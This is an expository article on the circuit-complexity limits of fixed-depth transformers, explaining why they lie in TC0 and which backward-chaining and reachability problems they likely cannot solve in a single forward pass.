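# Can a fixed-depth transformer chain backwards from a goal? Circuit depth, parallel shortcuts and apparent multi-step regression

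## Backward chaining, layers and the question of depth

Backward chaining is reasoning that starts at the goal and works back. Someone who wants to establish a fact asks what must come immediately before it, then what must come before that, and stops at something already known. Many theorem provers and logic-programming languages work this way, and chess programmers use the same idea to build endgame tables backwards from the final positions. Writers on planning often call it regression. Forward chaining starts from the known facts and derives new ones until it reaches the goal.

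In both forward and backward chaining, each step usually depends on the result of the one before it. A transformer, the neural network design behind most current large language models, passes its input through a stack of layers, and in the standard design the number of layers is the same whether a question takes two steps or two hundred. Yet some trained transformers answer questions that seem to require many steps back from the goal, without writing out any of the steps in between.

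### An example with eight hops

Suppose a network receives these rules, in this order, followed by a question:

> M follows from R. Z follows from Y. G follows from H. W follows from K. D follows from K. T follows from B. X follows from R. K follows from S. H follows from T. Q follows from W. R follows from D. B follows from M. V follows from Z. Does G follow from S?

Eight of the thirteen rules form a chain from the start S to the goal G, through K, D, R, M, B, T and H. The other five are distractions. Each link is a hop, which means applying one rule or, in a graph, following one edge.

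Backward chaining starts at G, finds the rule that yields G and gets H, then finds the rule that yields H and gets T, and reaches S after eight hops. No fact here follows from two different facts, so the walk back never forks. A walk forward from S forks at K and again at R, which is one reason to prefer starting from the goal. The rules at the two ends of the chain reveal little about the answer. If the first rule read "M follows from Y" instead, every rule that mentions S or G would stay the same, but the walk back from G would end at Y and the answer would be no.

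Done this way, each hop is also a serial step, one that cannot begin until the previous step's result is available. For example, looking up what comes before H requires having H first. But the number of serial steps depends on the method, while the problem fixes the number of hops, so a cleverer method might cover eight hops in fewer than eight serial steps.

### What a layer does

A transformer first cuts its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then go through L layers, each with two parts. The first part, attention, moves information between positions. At every position, it computes weights over that position and the earlier ones, and combines their contents according to those weights. The feedforward part then processes the vector at each position separately.

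Both parts add their output to the vector already there. Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, write this as

x(i, ℓ) = x(i, ℓ−1) + a(i, ℓ) + m(i, ℓ)

where x(i, ℓ) is the vector at position i after layer ℓ, a is what attention contributed and m is what the feedforward part contributed. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. It serves as the memory of the network at that position, since anything that an early layer adds stays available to later layers unless something overwrites it. After the last layer the network converts the final position's vector into a probability for each possible next token. One such run, from the input to one output token, is a forward pass.

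Attention layers could implement backward chaining at one hop per layer. In a rule such as "G follows from H", the conclusion comes before the premise, so an early layer can copy G into the position of H, which then carries both. The last position, which has copied the goal G from the question, attends to the premise marked with G and retrieves H. The next layer uses H in the same way to retrieve T from "H follows from T".

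### Why a longer prompt adds no serial depth

Now suppose that layer k, at some position, has just worked out that H follows from T. The attention of layer k at every other position draws on what layer k−1 left behind, and T was not yet there. Layer k+1 is therefore the first that can carry T to another position. (The feedforward part does work on what its own layer's attention has just fetched, so a fussier count would give two small steps per layer. The total is still a fixed multiple of L.)

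Any chain of dependent results from an input token to the answer climbs at least one layer each time it moves to another position, so the number of layers limits the chain's length. Adding a thousand tokens to the prompt adds a thousand positions but no layers. The extra positions do allow more parallel computation. A network can work back from G at one position while it works back from M at another, and it may be able to make good use of this.

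In *The Topological Trouble With Transformers*, Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026) describe a prompt about Fred that mentions a day off, a fishing pole and a drive to "the bank". In their illustration, the network identifies this as a river bank only at the sixth layer, so layers one to five cannot use that interpretation when processing later words. When asked whether Fred will find a cash machine at this bank, the model they tried answered that it was highly likely. They note that newer models make this mistake much less often, but information still flows in the same direction, so a state that depends on an earlier state has to sit deeper in the stack.

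An ordinary transformer can return information from its upper layers to its lower ones only by writing a token. That token enters at the bottom, and the next forward pass can apply all L layers to it. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) base their measure in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* on this constraint. They measure the length of the longest computation a model can do between one readable token and the next.

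By their count, a longer prompt does add a little depth if each elementary operation can combine only two numbers, because a sum over T positions in attention then takes a tree of additions log₂ T levels high. For Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, Brown-Cohen and colleagues get an upper bound on depth of 11,322 + 20·log₂ T operations. At the maximum prompt length this comes to 11,662, about three per cent more than for a single token. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, consider a model with vectors of 4,000 numbers in which every layer attends to the whole prompt. Its depth would less than double between a prompt of one token and a prompt of a billion.

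The number of layers matters far more. Sheffield and colleagues find that depth tracks layer count closely across open-weight models, with some exceptions, and that it has grown only slowly in recent years. Less is publicly known about closed models. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said that the depth of the company's frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. But Fortune (2026), following The Information, reported that Astra uses recurrent depth, a design that runs the same block of layers several times. If so, counting only its distinct layers understates its depth.

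### Circuits and the ladder of classes

Theorists prove things about what a fixed number of layers can do by translating the network into a circuit, a set of simple gates wired without loops that leads from input bits to an output. A circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that a circuit of depth d can run in time proportional to d if every gate has its own processor, so the smallest possible depth measures how much of a computation has to be serial even with unlimited processors.

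Circuit size must be limited, because a gigantic lookup table can compute any function in very little depth. The usual limit is polynomial size, which means the number of gates may grow no faster than some fixed power of the input length n. Each circuit handles inputs of only one length, so a problem needs a family of circuits, one for each n. The classes below also require the family to be uniform, meaning that a single simple program can print the circuit for any length. Without this requirement, circuit families can "solve" problems that no algorithm can, as Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) explain in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*.

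The last component is the threshold gate, which takes any number of bits and outputs whether at least k (or at most k) of them are 1. Majority vote is a familiar example. One threshold gate can process the whole input in a single step, somewhat as attention processes the whole prompt.

| Class | Which problems it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| TC0 | those that polynomial-size circuits of threshold gates solve in constant depth, however long the input | multiplying two n-bit numbers |
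| NC1 | those that circuits solve in depth proportional to log n, with a bounded number of inputs per gate | working out where five objects end up after a long list of rearrangements |
| LOGSPACE | those that a program solves with working memory for only a few counters and pointers into the input | deciding whether two towns are connected when every road runs both ways |
| NL | the same, but the program may guess, and a yes needs only one run of lucky guesses | deciding whether a route exists when the roads are one-way |
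| P | those that a program solves in time polynomial in n | deciding whether a goal follows from rules with several premises each, such as "C follows from A and B" |

The NC1 example goes back to David Barrington's theorem that every problem in NC1 reduces to composing a long sequence of permutations of just five objects. *Topology inside NC¹* (Allender, Pochuev and colleagues, 2026) restates the theorem in its own construction. The theorem is useful because researchers can easily ask a language model to track a few shuffled objects.

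Each class in the table provably contains the one above it. A circuit of small gates can count the 1s among n bits in depth proportional to log n, so such circuits can replace every threshold gate in a constant-depth circuit, and TC0 lies inside NC1. A program can evaluate a circuit of logarithmic depth one branch at a time, storing only the current path, so NC1 lies inside LOGSPACE. A program that is allowed to guess doesn't have to, so LOGSPACE lies inside NL. An NL machine has so little memory that it has only polynomially many possible states, and an ordinary program can search all of them for a route to an accepting state, so NL lies inside P.

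Nobody has proved that any of these four steps enlarges the class, so all five classes could be the same. Almost no one in the field expects that, and results about transformers routinely assume that the gaps exist. For instance, the hardness result in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) relies on a gap between constant and logarithmic depth, which the paper describes as widely believed and unproven.

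Proofs are still a long way off. Below TC0, constant-depth circuits with only AND, OR and NOT gates provably cannot compute a majority vote, but progress nearly stops once threshold gates are allowed. In *Super-quadratic Lower Bounds for Depth-2 Linear Threshold Circuits*, Chen, Tal and Wang (2026) exhibited a function that needs nearly n^2.5 gates in a circuit with two layers of threshold gates. The previous record, just short of n², had stood for a decade. Their function comes from a class that theorists believe to be far larger than P. Showing that a problem lies outside TC0 would require a lower bound that grows faster than every power of n, at every constant depth.

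A claim from late 2026 does not change this. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem*, the researchers Or Zamir and Ryan Williams noticed in an OpenAI preprint a proof that any circuit that checks a list for duplicates needs slightly more than linearly many gates. Independent specialists have yet to confirm it. Even if they do, the bound applies to size and not depth, since a circuit can find duplicates in constant depth by comparing all pairs in the list at once.

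The ladder matters here because Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers stays inside TC0, given a modest assumption about the precision of its arithmetic. No such network can therefore solve a problem outside TC0 exactly at every input length. Merrill and Sabharwal stress that the result is asymptotic. It concerns what happens as the input grows, and a transformer may handle short inputs easily. The result doesn't rule out eight hops, and a network with eighty layers has room for many times that number of serial steps, so we can't tell from the theory alone how the network in the example above got its answer.

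### Looking inside

Three measurement tools recur in the experiments. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on a network's internal vectors to test whether they contain a given piece of information. Activation patching copies one component's activity from a run on one prompt into a run on another and measures how much the answer changes. An attention map shows how much weight each position gives to every other position at a given layer.

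A hop-by-hop walk should be visible in probes, patching experiments and attention maps. Probes at the last position would detect H first, T a layer or so later, then B. Patching in a different fact where T appears should make the rest of the walk continue from that fact. Attention from the last position would move from rule to rule along the chain, from G towards S. Brinkmann and colleagues found largely this pattern in a six-layer network that climbs small trees one level per layer.

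At that rate, eight hops take at least eight layers, plus one to mark the premises with their conclusions. A six-layer network that reliably answered questions like the example would have to use another method, and an eighty-layer network could use one too. A network that answers the eight-hop example in one forward pass may have worked backwards from G hop by hop, worked out stretches of the chain in parallel and then joined them, or used some regularity in the prompt that gives the right answer without the chain.

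## Why a fixed-depth transformer stays inside the class TC0

The proof that transformers stay inside TC0 is a recipe for rebuilding them as circuits. Given a transformer with L layers, Merrill and Sabharwal construct, for each prompt length n, a circuit of threshold gates that gives the same output as the network on every prompt of that length. They assume that every number in the network fits into c·log n bits for some constant c, and that the network's components need a similarly small amount of working memory. The circuits then have polynomial size, a program with logarithmic memory can print them, and their depth is

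3 + (9 + 2S) · L

where S is the depth of a circuit that adds up n of these short numbers. S does not grow with n, so the total doesn't either. For a six-layer network it is 57 + 12S, whether the prompt has a hundred tokens or a hundred million.

For a prompt of a million tokens, log₂ n is about 20. A few times 20 bits are enough to record one or several positions in the prompt, but far too few to store the whole prompt. No single vector can hold all the rules of a long chaining problem, so the network has to spread the work over many positions.

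### The proof, layer by layer

Most of the circuit consists of lookup tables. A function of b bits has 2^b possible inputs, which is n^c when b is c·log₂ n. This number is polynomial in n, so the circuit can include one AND gate for every possible input. On any given input, exactly one of these gates outputs 1. For each bit of the answer, an OR gate combines the AND gates for the inputs where that bit should be 1. With a level of NOT gates at the bottom, each table has depth three, however complicated the function is.

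An attention head at position i computes

a_i = Σ_j (s_ij / Z_i) · h_j

where h_j is the vector at position j, s_ij is the raw weight that position i gives to position j, and Z_i is the sum of those weights. The circuit carries out a whole layer in five stages:

1. A lookup table computes s_ij from the two vectors h_i and h_j, for all pairs of positions at the same time (depth 3).
2. An adder sums n of these weights to get Z_i (depth S).
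3. Another table divides each weight by Z_i and multiplies the result by h_j (depth 3).
4. An adder sums the n products (depth S).
5. A last table does everything that happens within one position, including the feedforward part and the addition to the residual stream (depth 3).

That makes 9 + 2S per layer. The extra 3 in the formula accounts for the table that turns each token and its position into a starting vector.

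The circuit needs threshold gates for the two sums, because a table would have to list every combination of values that n short numbers can take, and there are far more than polynomially many. Merrill and Sabharwal convert each floating-point number to an integer, add the integers exactly, and truncate the total to the permitted length. The integers are at most polynomially long, because an exponent with so few bits can shift a number by only polynomially many places. A classical construction adds n such integers in constant depth. Threshold gates count the 1s in every binary column at once, and a fixed number of further levels handles the carries.

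After the cut, every position again holds a short vector, so the next layer starts with the same kind of input as the previous one. Stacking L such blocks therefore only multiplies the depth by L.

The tables can hold any function of short inputs, so the proof doesn't depend on the details of attention scores or feedforward networks. It would cover a network whose feedforward part computed a far more complicated function than any real one does. The depth stays low because each layer gathers information from other positions only once, and only by addition.

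### What fits into constant depth

TC0 circuits can compute much more than their constant depth might suggest. *Transformers in DLOGTIME-Uniform TC0* (Chiang, 2024) lists the arithmetic operations that these circuits can perform even on numbers with polynomially many bits. The circuits do this by replacing a serial procedure with many operations done in parallel.

| Task | How a constant-depth circuit can do it |
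|---|---|
| Counting the 1s among n bits | One threshold gate for every k tests whether there are at least k. The largest k that passes is the count. |
| Adding two numbers | The circuit works out all carries at once. A carry reaches a column if some lower column produces one and every column in between passes it on. |
| Multiplying two numbers | Each 1 in the second number contributes a shifted copy of the first, and the circuit adds all the copies together. |
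| Sorting n items | The circuit compares every pair at once. The number of items that belong before a given item is its place in the list. |
| Dividing | The circuit computes many powers of one number at once and sums them as a series that approximates the reciprocal. |

Sorting is a useful comparison for backward chaining. Textbook sorting methods make a long sequence of comparisons in which later ones depend on earlier ones, but sorting can be done without such a sequence. A network that sorts a thousand items in a few layers has not performed a thousand serial steps.

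Integer division is among the hardest problems in the class. Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers*, translate every transformer of this kind into one sentence of first-order logic, extended with a quantifier that is true when at least half of the positions meet a condition. Every problem these sentences can express reduces to integer division. So for any such transformer and any prompt, simple formulas define two integers, and a particular bit of their quotient is the network's answer.

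Two questions about the same text can fall on opposite sides of the boundary of TC0. Checking that the brackets match in formulas such as (0 AND NOT 1) OR (NOT 0 AND 1) is a TC0 problem. Deciding whether such formulas are true is as hard as any problem in NC1, so, as Chiang points out, a transformer of this kind cannot do it at every length unless TC0 and NC1 are the same class. Chaining problems also fall on both sides of this boundary, as the next section explains.

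### Attention and uniformity

The earliest results of this type covered hard attention, in which each position copies from a single other position. This is enough to retrieve one premise, which is one hop of a chain. But a network restricted to hard attention cannot count, and the corresponding circuit class, AC0, has only AND, OR and NOT gates. According to *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (2026), hard-attention networks that read the whole input at once cannot determine which of two symbols is in the majority, or whether the number of 1s is odd.

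Average-hard attention splits the weight evenly among the positions that tie for the highest score, so it can average over the whole prompt and therefore count. Softmax attention, the kind used in real models, gives every position some weight. *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (2023) traces how the TC0 bound was extended from average-hard to softmax attention while the conditions on the circuits became stricter. A transformer with rotary position embeddings, a common way to encode token positions, also stays in TC0.

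The conditions on the circuits concern uniformity. In Merrill and Sabharwal's first proof, a program with logarithmic memory prints the circuits. They pad every block to the same size with unused gates, so the program can calculate a gate's number from its layer and position instead of storing it. Their later paper on logic strengthens the condition to logarithmic time, so a program can determine a gate's type, and whether two gates are connected, in about log n steps.

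This yields a limit that doesn't depend on any unproved conjecture. The permanent of a table of 0s and 1s is the number of ways to pair each row with its own column so that every pair meets at a 1. Complexity theorists have proved that log-time-uniform TC0 circuits cannot compute it, so these transformers can't either. Computing the permanent is far harder than following a chain, though, and the limits that matter for chaining still depend on conjectures.

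### Precision

Real networks store each number in 16 or sometimes 8 bits, however long the prompt is. A transformer modeled with a fixed number of bits is weaker than the theorem allows. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) reports that such a transformer can compute only functions in AC0, even if its vectors grow polynomially with the prompt length and it writes about log n steps of reasoning.

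Chiang, Cholak and Pillay (2023), in *Tighter Bounds on the Expressivity of Transformer Encoders*, derive a different upper bound for fixed-precision transformers. They assume that the vectors have a fixed length and that the network computes averages exactly before rounding them. They can then express any such network in a logic that counts symbols but distinguishes positions only by their remainders, such as odd or even. That logic can describe strings with equally many 0s and 1s. It cannot describe a block of 0s followed by an equally long block of 1s, because it cannot detect when a 0 is swapped with a 1 a suitable distance away. AC0 circuits can recognize the two equal blocks by checking that the symbols change exactly once, at the midpoint, but they cannot compare the number of 0s and 1s in a scrambled string. "Fixed precision" therefore covers several models, and Chiang warns that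 the choice of rounding rule alone can change what a transformer can compute.

How much this matters at realistic lengths depends on the number format. With too few bits, a weight of 1/n rounds to zero and a head can no longer spread its attention over the whole prompt. Merrill and Sabharwal calculate that this happens beyond about 2,048 tokens in an 8-bit format, but only beyond 2^26 (some 67 million) in an ordinary 16-bit format. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format with a larger exponent that is common in training, the limit is 2^134. A 16-bit network on a realistic prompt can therefore do the averaging that the fixed-precision results rule out, which is the main reason for studying precision that grows with log n. *Every Bit Counts* (2026) also argues that precision is more than a technicality in such proofs, using the task of checking whether two strings are identical.

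Giving a transformer more than log n bits of precision adds little computational power. Chiang showed that softmax transformers with polynomially many bits remain in TC0, and so do average-hard transformers with rational weights and no rounding, provided they have no layer normalisation. Numbers this long are impractical for lookup tables, so he uses the constant-depth circuits for long multiplication and division. In the unrounded case, each layer can lengthen the numbers by a factor of about n. After L layers, they can have on the order of n^L times as many bits as at the start, which is still polynomial because L is fixed.

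With unlimited precision, however, a transformer can recognise a language that no program can decide, as Dooley, Yang and colleagues (2026) show in *VC Dimension and Expressivity of Real-Valued Transformers*. Their transformer accepts a string when the share of 1s falls below a certain uncomputable real number, so nobody could build it. They also find a limit that holds even with unlimited precision. By varying its weights, a fixed architecture can produce every possible pattern of yes and no answers on at most about n⁴ prompts of length n. A function that depends only on how often each of six symbols appears can answer yes or no independently for each of about n⁵ combinations of counts, so some of these functions must be out of reach. This result doesn't depend on any conjecture, such as TC0 being smaller than NC1, but it shows only that such functions exist, and they need not be computable.

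The 2026 work closest to real networks studies what transformers can do rather than what they can't. In *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, Brösamle and Eckstein (2026) construct softmax transformers that work with heavily rounded numbers. They first design a network with average-hard attention whose internal values are all −1, 0 or 1. Then they scale up its attention scores until softmax selects nearly the same positions, and add feedforward layers that correct any value that has drifted by up to a quarter. They estimate that bfloat16 is precise enough for contexts of up to roughly 10^38 tokens, whereas rounding can break older constructions at short lengths even with 32 bits.

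The networks' depth and width grow with the logarithm of the context length, which lets them recognise, in one forward pass, any language that a finite-state machine can recognise. This is consistent with the TC0 bound, which covers networks of fixed depth. The result sets no new upper limit on what transformers can compute, but it suggests that extra layers can substitute for numerical precision.

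Brösamle and Eckstein tested that suggestion on small models that solve Sudokus by writing out a search. Six-layer models trained on solutions of up to 16,384 tokens did badly on the long ones. Adding two layers fixed this, but switching from 16-bit to 32-bit activations made almost no difference. This is some evidence that in practice too little depth limits models before too little precision does, though it doesn't test the TC0 bound, because these models write their steps down.

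### Fixed depth, and how close the bound is

The proof depends mainly on the assumption that L stays fixed as n grows. If a designer adds layers for longer prompts, circuit depth grows with the number of layers and is no longer constant. The proof also fails once the network can read its own output as new input. Real models have a maximum prompt length, which makes statements about growing n harder to apply to them. Later sections discuss all three points.

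The theorem gives only an upper bound. A transformer might be much weaker, since attention compares pairs of positions and so does roughly n² units of work per layer, while a TC0 circuit may have n³ or even n¹⁰ gates. However, *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (2025) proves that log-precision transformers can simulate every logspace-uniform TC0 circuit if the prompt ends with enough meaningless filler tokens to provide a position for each gate.

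*Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (Svete, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) extends this to an exact match. With polynomially many filler tokens, transformers with growing precision compute exactly logspace-uniform TC0, and those with constant precision compute exactly logspace-uniform AC0. This holds for both softmax and average-hard attention. Extra width adds no power once each vector has room for the log n bits that identify a position, and neither does precision beyond log n. Svete and colleagues conjecture that transformers without filler tokens cannot compute some functions in the class.

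A construction by Merrill and Sabharwal shows how layers correspond to serial steps. A transformer with 2d layers can evaluate a threshold circuit of depth d if the prompt spells out both the circuit and its input. For each level of the circuit, one layer fetches the values that each gate needs, and the next counts them and applies the threshold.

### The parallelism tradeoff

Merrill and Sabharwal think transformers are in TC0 because they were designed to run fast on many processors, as shallow circuits do. During training, a transformer processes all positions of a text at once, which makes it practical to train on enormous amounts of data. An ordinary recurrent network has to finish one word before it starts the next, which gives it a chain of dependent steps as long as the text but makes it slow to train. Merrill and Sabharwal conclude that any architecture as parallelisable as the transformer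 will have similar limits, which they call the parallelism tradeoff. Since training at scale seems to require parallelism, they think any large language model may have these limits.

The limit is a theorem only for transformers. Merrill and Sabharwal present as speculation the wider idea that any architecture as parallelisable as the transformer has a similar limit, and its strength depends on what "as parallelisable" means. The limit follows by definition if the phrase means that constant-depth, polynomial-size threshold circuits can do the computation, but not if it means that the network trains efficiently on today's hardware. For example, an architecture whose depth grows with log n is still highly parallel, needing about 20 rounds for a million tokens, but the TC0 bound does not apply to it. Svete and colleagues describe something closer to a limited amount of serial time to divide between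 depth and precision. Since precision beyond log n bits gains nothing, they recommend using the rest for depth.

It is also unclear how much the limitation hurts. Merrill and Sabharwal say that answering this would first require working out which kinds of reasoning language models need and whether those fall outside TC0. They also raise the possibility, without evidence, that shallow computation might help by narrowing the range of solutions that training has to search.

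The tradeoff is also weaker for a model that generates text token by token than for one that answers in a single forward pass. Training text already contains every token, so the network can learn from all positions in parallel. When it later generates text, it can carry out a long sequence of dependent steps by reading back its own tokens, even though training on existing text never required such a sequence.

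## How hard it is to follow a chain

The TC0 bound only restricts a transformer on problems outside TC0, and chaining problems vary widely in difficulty. Some probably lie just outside the class, and at least one is provably far outside it. A small change to the rules, such as letting a conclusion depend on two facts instead of one, can move a problem into a higher complexity class.

Theorists place a problem on the ladder by showing that it is complete for a class. A problem is complete if it belongs to the class and a simple translation, called a reduction, turns every other problem in the class into it. Textbooks often allow reductions that use logarithmic memory, but such a reduction could solve any LOGSPACE problem by itself, so nearly every problem in LOGSPACE would count as complete for it. Conclusions about transformers on the lower rungs require reductions that themselves fit into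 constant depth, because then a constant-depth circuit for the complete problem would yield one for every problem in the class. Reductions of this kind exist for the first four problems below.

### Shuffling five cups

Suppose five cups stand in a row, with a coin under one of them. Someone swaps the cups in places 1 and 3, then 3 and 5, then 2 and 5, and the coin ends up in place 2. Working backwards, we find that the coin was in place 5 before the last swap, place 3 before the second, and place 1 at the start.

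This puzzle is complete for NC1 when the list of moves can have any length. It belongs to NC1 because a circuit can combine neighbouring moves in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and finish n moves in about log₂ n rounds. It is hard for NC1 because the proof of Barrington's theorem shows how to turn the evaluation of any NC1 circuit into an instance of the puzzle.

Barrington turns each gate into a list of moves that cycles all five cups if the gate outputs 1 and has no overall effect if it outputs 0. For an AND gate, the list goes through the moves for the first condition, then those for the second, then undoes the first and finally undoes the second. If either condition is false, its moves do nothing and the other's cancel out. If both are true, the overall effect is

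σ τ σ⁻¹ τ⁻¹

where σ and τ are the two cycles. Let σ be (1 2 3 4 5), which sends place 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and so on, and let τ be (1 3 5 4 2). Carried out from left to right, the four steps give (1 3 2 5 4), which again moves every cup, so following a single coin is enough to read off the answer. An AND gate makes the list about four times longer. A circuit of depth c·log₂ n therefore needs about n^(2c) moves, which is still polynomial. Each move depends on at most one input bit, so the reduction needs hardly any depth.

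The construction fails with four cups or fewer, because repeatedly combining moves in this way eventually produces no effect. Constant-depth threshold circuits can track this few cups.

*Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) applies this to multi-hop questions. If TC0 and NC1 differ, a transformer generally needs more layers as the number of hops grows, even when there are only five entities and the relations just permute them.

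### Following single pointers

The coin can be in only five places, whereas a chain of rules can pass through as many letters as the prompt contains. In the eight-hop example from S to G, the path back never forks, so tracing it is like following parent pointers up a tree. A program only has to remember the current letter, so the problem is in LOGSPACE.

Following a chain of pointers is complete for LOGSPACE. A program with logarithmic memory has only polynomially many possible states, if a state includes the contents of its memory and its place in the input. Each state has exactly one successor, so one can list all the states with a pointer from each to the next. The program answers yes exactly when the path from its starting state reaches an accepting state. Adding a step counter to each state rules out loops, so the pointers form a set of trees. Computing each pointer requires reading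 only one input bit, so a constant-depth circuit can compute all the pointers at once.

The difficulty depends on the question asked and the format of the input. If all pointers lead to a single root, every climb ends there, so the hard question is whether a climb passes through a particular node. The hardness result applies to pointers listed in arbitrary order. If the prompt instead writes the tree as nested brackets, a node's ancestors are the brackets around it, and a constant-depth circuit can find them by counting.

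### When the walk back forks

Now suppose G follows from H by one rule and from P by another. Working back from G then means choosing between H and P, and each later step may involve another choice. This is the problem of finding a route along one-way roads, which theorists call reachability in a directed graph.

Reachability is complete for NL by almost the same reduction. A program that may guess has several possible next states instead of one, and it answers yes if some path through its states leads to acceptance. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) cites Neil Immerman's proof that completeness holds even under first-order reductions, which constant-depth circuits can compute. Reachability is therefore not in uniform TC0 unless LOGSPACE equals NL.

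Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024), in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, call the same problem derivability. They treat nodes as partial solutions and edges as legal single steps, and ask whether some sequence of steps leads from a starting point to a finished solution. They also discuss 2-SAT, another NL-complete problem, in which every condition has the form "A or B". Each condition is equivalent to two one-way rules, "if not A, then B" and "if not B, then A".

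If every road runs both ways, reachability drops to LOGSPACE, by a theorem Omer Reingold published in 2008. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) describes graph connectivity as complete for LOGSPACE in one passage and for NL in another. These descriptions are consistent if the first refers to two-way roads and the second to one-way roads.

### Rules with several conditions

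So far each rule has had one condition, but a rule can have several. For example, G might follow from C and D together, C from A and B, and D from C and E. Working backwards from G, we must then establish both C and D, which in turn require A, B and E. Logicians call rules of this form Horn clauses, and Horn entailment is the problem of deciding whether a goal follows from them.

In this small example, C comes up twice. In larger ones, the repetition can grow exponentially. Suppose G follows from two facts, both of those follow from the same third fact, that fact follows from two more, and so on for twenty rounds. A naive search back from G reaches the last fact 2²⁰ times, or about a million. An ordinary program avoids this by recording which facts it has established, but that record can take far more than logarithmic memory.

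Horn entailment is P-complete because its rules can describe any circuit. Each gate has two possible facts, such as "gate 7 outputs 1" and "gate 7 outputs 0". If gate 7 is an AND of gates 3 and 5, the first fact follows from "gate 3 outputs 1" and "gate 5 outputs 1" together. The second follows from either "gate 3 outputs 0" or "gate 5 outputs 0". Deciding whether the output gate's "outputs 1" fact follows from the inputs is therefore the same as evaluating the circuit.

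Even a modest increase in depth is unlikely to be enough for Horn problems. Merrill and Sabharwal show that transformers whose depth grows with log n can solve reachability. They add that such transformers cannot solve Horn problems unless P equals NC, the class of problems that polynomial-size circuits can solve in depth bounded by a fixed power of log n. Most theorists doubt that P equals NC.

### Prerequisite trees

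Rules with several conditions are easier to follow if they form a shallow tree in which each fact is used in only one rule. In *Circuit Complexity of Hierarchical Knowledge Tracing and Implications for Log-Precision Transformers*, Liu, Baraniuk and Sonkar (2026) study a case from educational software. Each concept above the basic ones has k prerequisites, and a student masters it after mastering a majority of them. The task is to decide whether the student has mastered the concept at the top, given which of the n basic concepts the student knows.

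The tree has log_k n levels, and a small fixed circuit can compute each majority, so the task lies in NC1. Liu and colleagues leave open whether it lies outside TC0, because proving that would separate TC0 from NC1.

A substitution in their paper gives a sharper result. A three-input majority vote becomes AND if one input is fixed at 0, and OR if it is fixed at 1. Any NC1 circuit unrolls into a balanced tree of ANDs and ORs over the input bits, their negations and constants, so the substitution turns it into a majority tree. Evaluating majority trees with three prerequisites per concept is therefore NC1-complete. No fixed-depth transformer can do this at every size unless TC0 equals NC1, in which case constant-depth circuits can.

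One unconditional result covers monotone threshold circuits, a weaker type of circuit that cannot use negation or negative weights. Changing an input of such a circuit from 0 to 1 can never change its output from 1 to 0. For every depth t, some t-level tree of alternating "all" and "any" requirements needs exponentially many gates in a monotone threshold circuit with t − 1 levels. However, transformers do use negative weights, and Liu and colleagues point out that general threshold circuits can compute these functions at much lower depth.

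They also trained four-layer transformers on majority trees with 27 to 729 basic concepts. The networks did no better than a simple model that received only the number of mastered concepts, with both scoring about 80 per cent on the smallest trees and 68 per cent on the largest. Shuffling the basic concepts scrambled the tree but hardly changed the transformers' accuracy, which suggests that they used a statistical shortcut based on counting. When the training also marked the subtrees and rewarded correct answers for each of them, accuracy rose above 99 per cent with 27 and 81 concepts, but reached only 77 per cent with 243 and did not improve noticeably with 729. Four layers were thus enough for the smaller trees, but the networks learned them only with the additional training signal.

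### Planning

In planning, an action can make facts false as well as true. Suppose three switches are off and the goal is to have all three on at once. Switch 1 can be turned on at any time. Turning on switch 2 requires switch 1 to be on, and turns switch 1 off. Turning on switch 3 requires switches 1 and 2 to be on, and turns both off.

The last action before the goal must have been to turn on switch 1, since turning on switch 2 or 3 would have turned switch 1 off. Just before that, switches 3 and 2 were on and switch 1 was off. Continuing in this way leads back to the start after seven actions. With n switches of this type, the shortest plan has 2ⁿ − 1 actions, so twenty switches take 1,048,575 actions.

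This puzzle is easy because the switches count in binary, so arithmetic gives the answer directly. The general problem is to decide whether a plan exists for any given list of actions. Tom Bylander proved in the 1990s that this problem is complete for PSPACE, the class of problems that a program can solve with polynomial memory and unlimited time. His reduction encodes such a program as a list of actions, roughly one for each combination of memory cell, symbol and internal state.

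### What a fixed number of layers rules out

Together, these results and the TC0 bound imply the following about a fixed-depth, log-precision transformer that answers in one forward pass.

| Problem | Complete for | If such a transformer solved it at every length |
|---|---|---|
| Composing permutations of five objects | NC1 | TC0 would equal NC1 |
| Following single pointers | LOGSPACE | TC0 would equal LOGSPACE |
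| Reachability along one-way edges | NL | TC0 would equal NL |
| Rules with several conditions | P | TC0 would equal P |
| Propositional planning | PSPACE | impossible, since PSPACE is provably larger than LOGSPACE |

The result in the last row doesn't depend on a conjecture. A program with logarithmic memory can compute Bylander's reduction and simulate the transformer. So if the transformer solved planning, every problem in PSPACE would be in LOGSPACE, which contradicts a classical theorem that programs with more memory can solve more problems. If the prompt limits plans to a polynomial number of actions, the problem is in NP, and the conclusion again depends on a conjecture.

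Making a transformer wider doesn't remove the conditional limits. Merrill and Sabharwal show that a fixed-depth transformer stays in TC0 even if its width grows polynomially with prompt length, as long as a program with logarithmic memory can compute its weights.

Another kind of evidence about reachability comes from the theory of computing clusters in which each machine holds only a small part of the data. A standard conjecture in that field is that such a cluster needs about log n rounds of communication to tell one large cycle from two cycles half its size. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* notes that, if the conjecture holds, reachability also needs about log n rounds, even with two-way edges.

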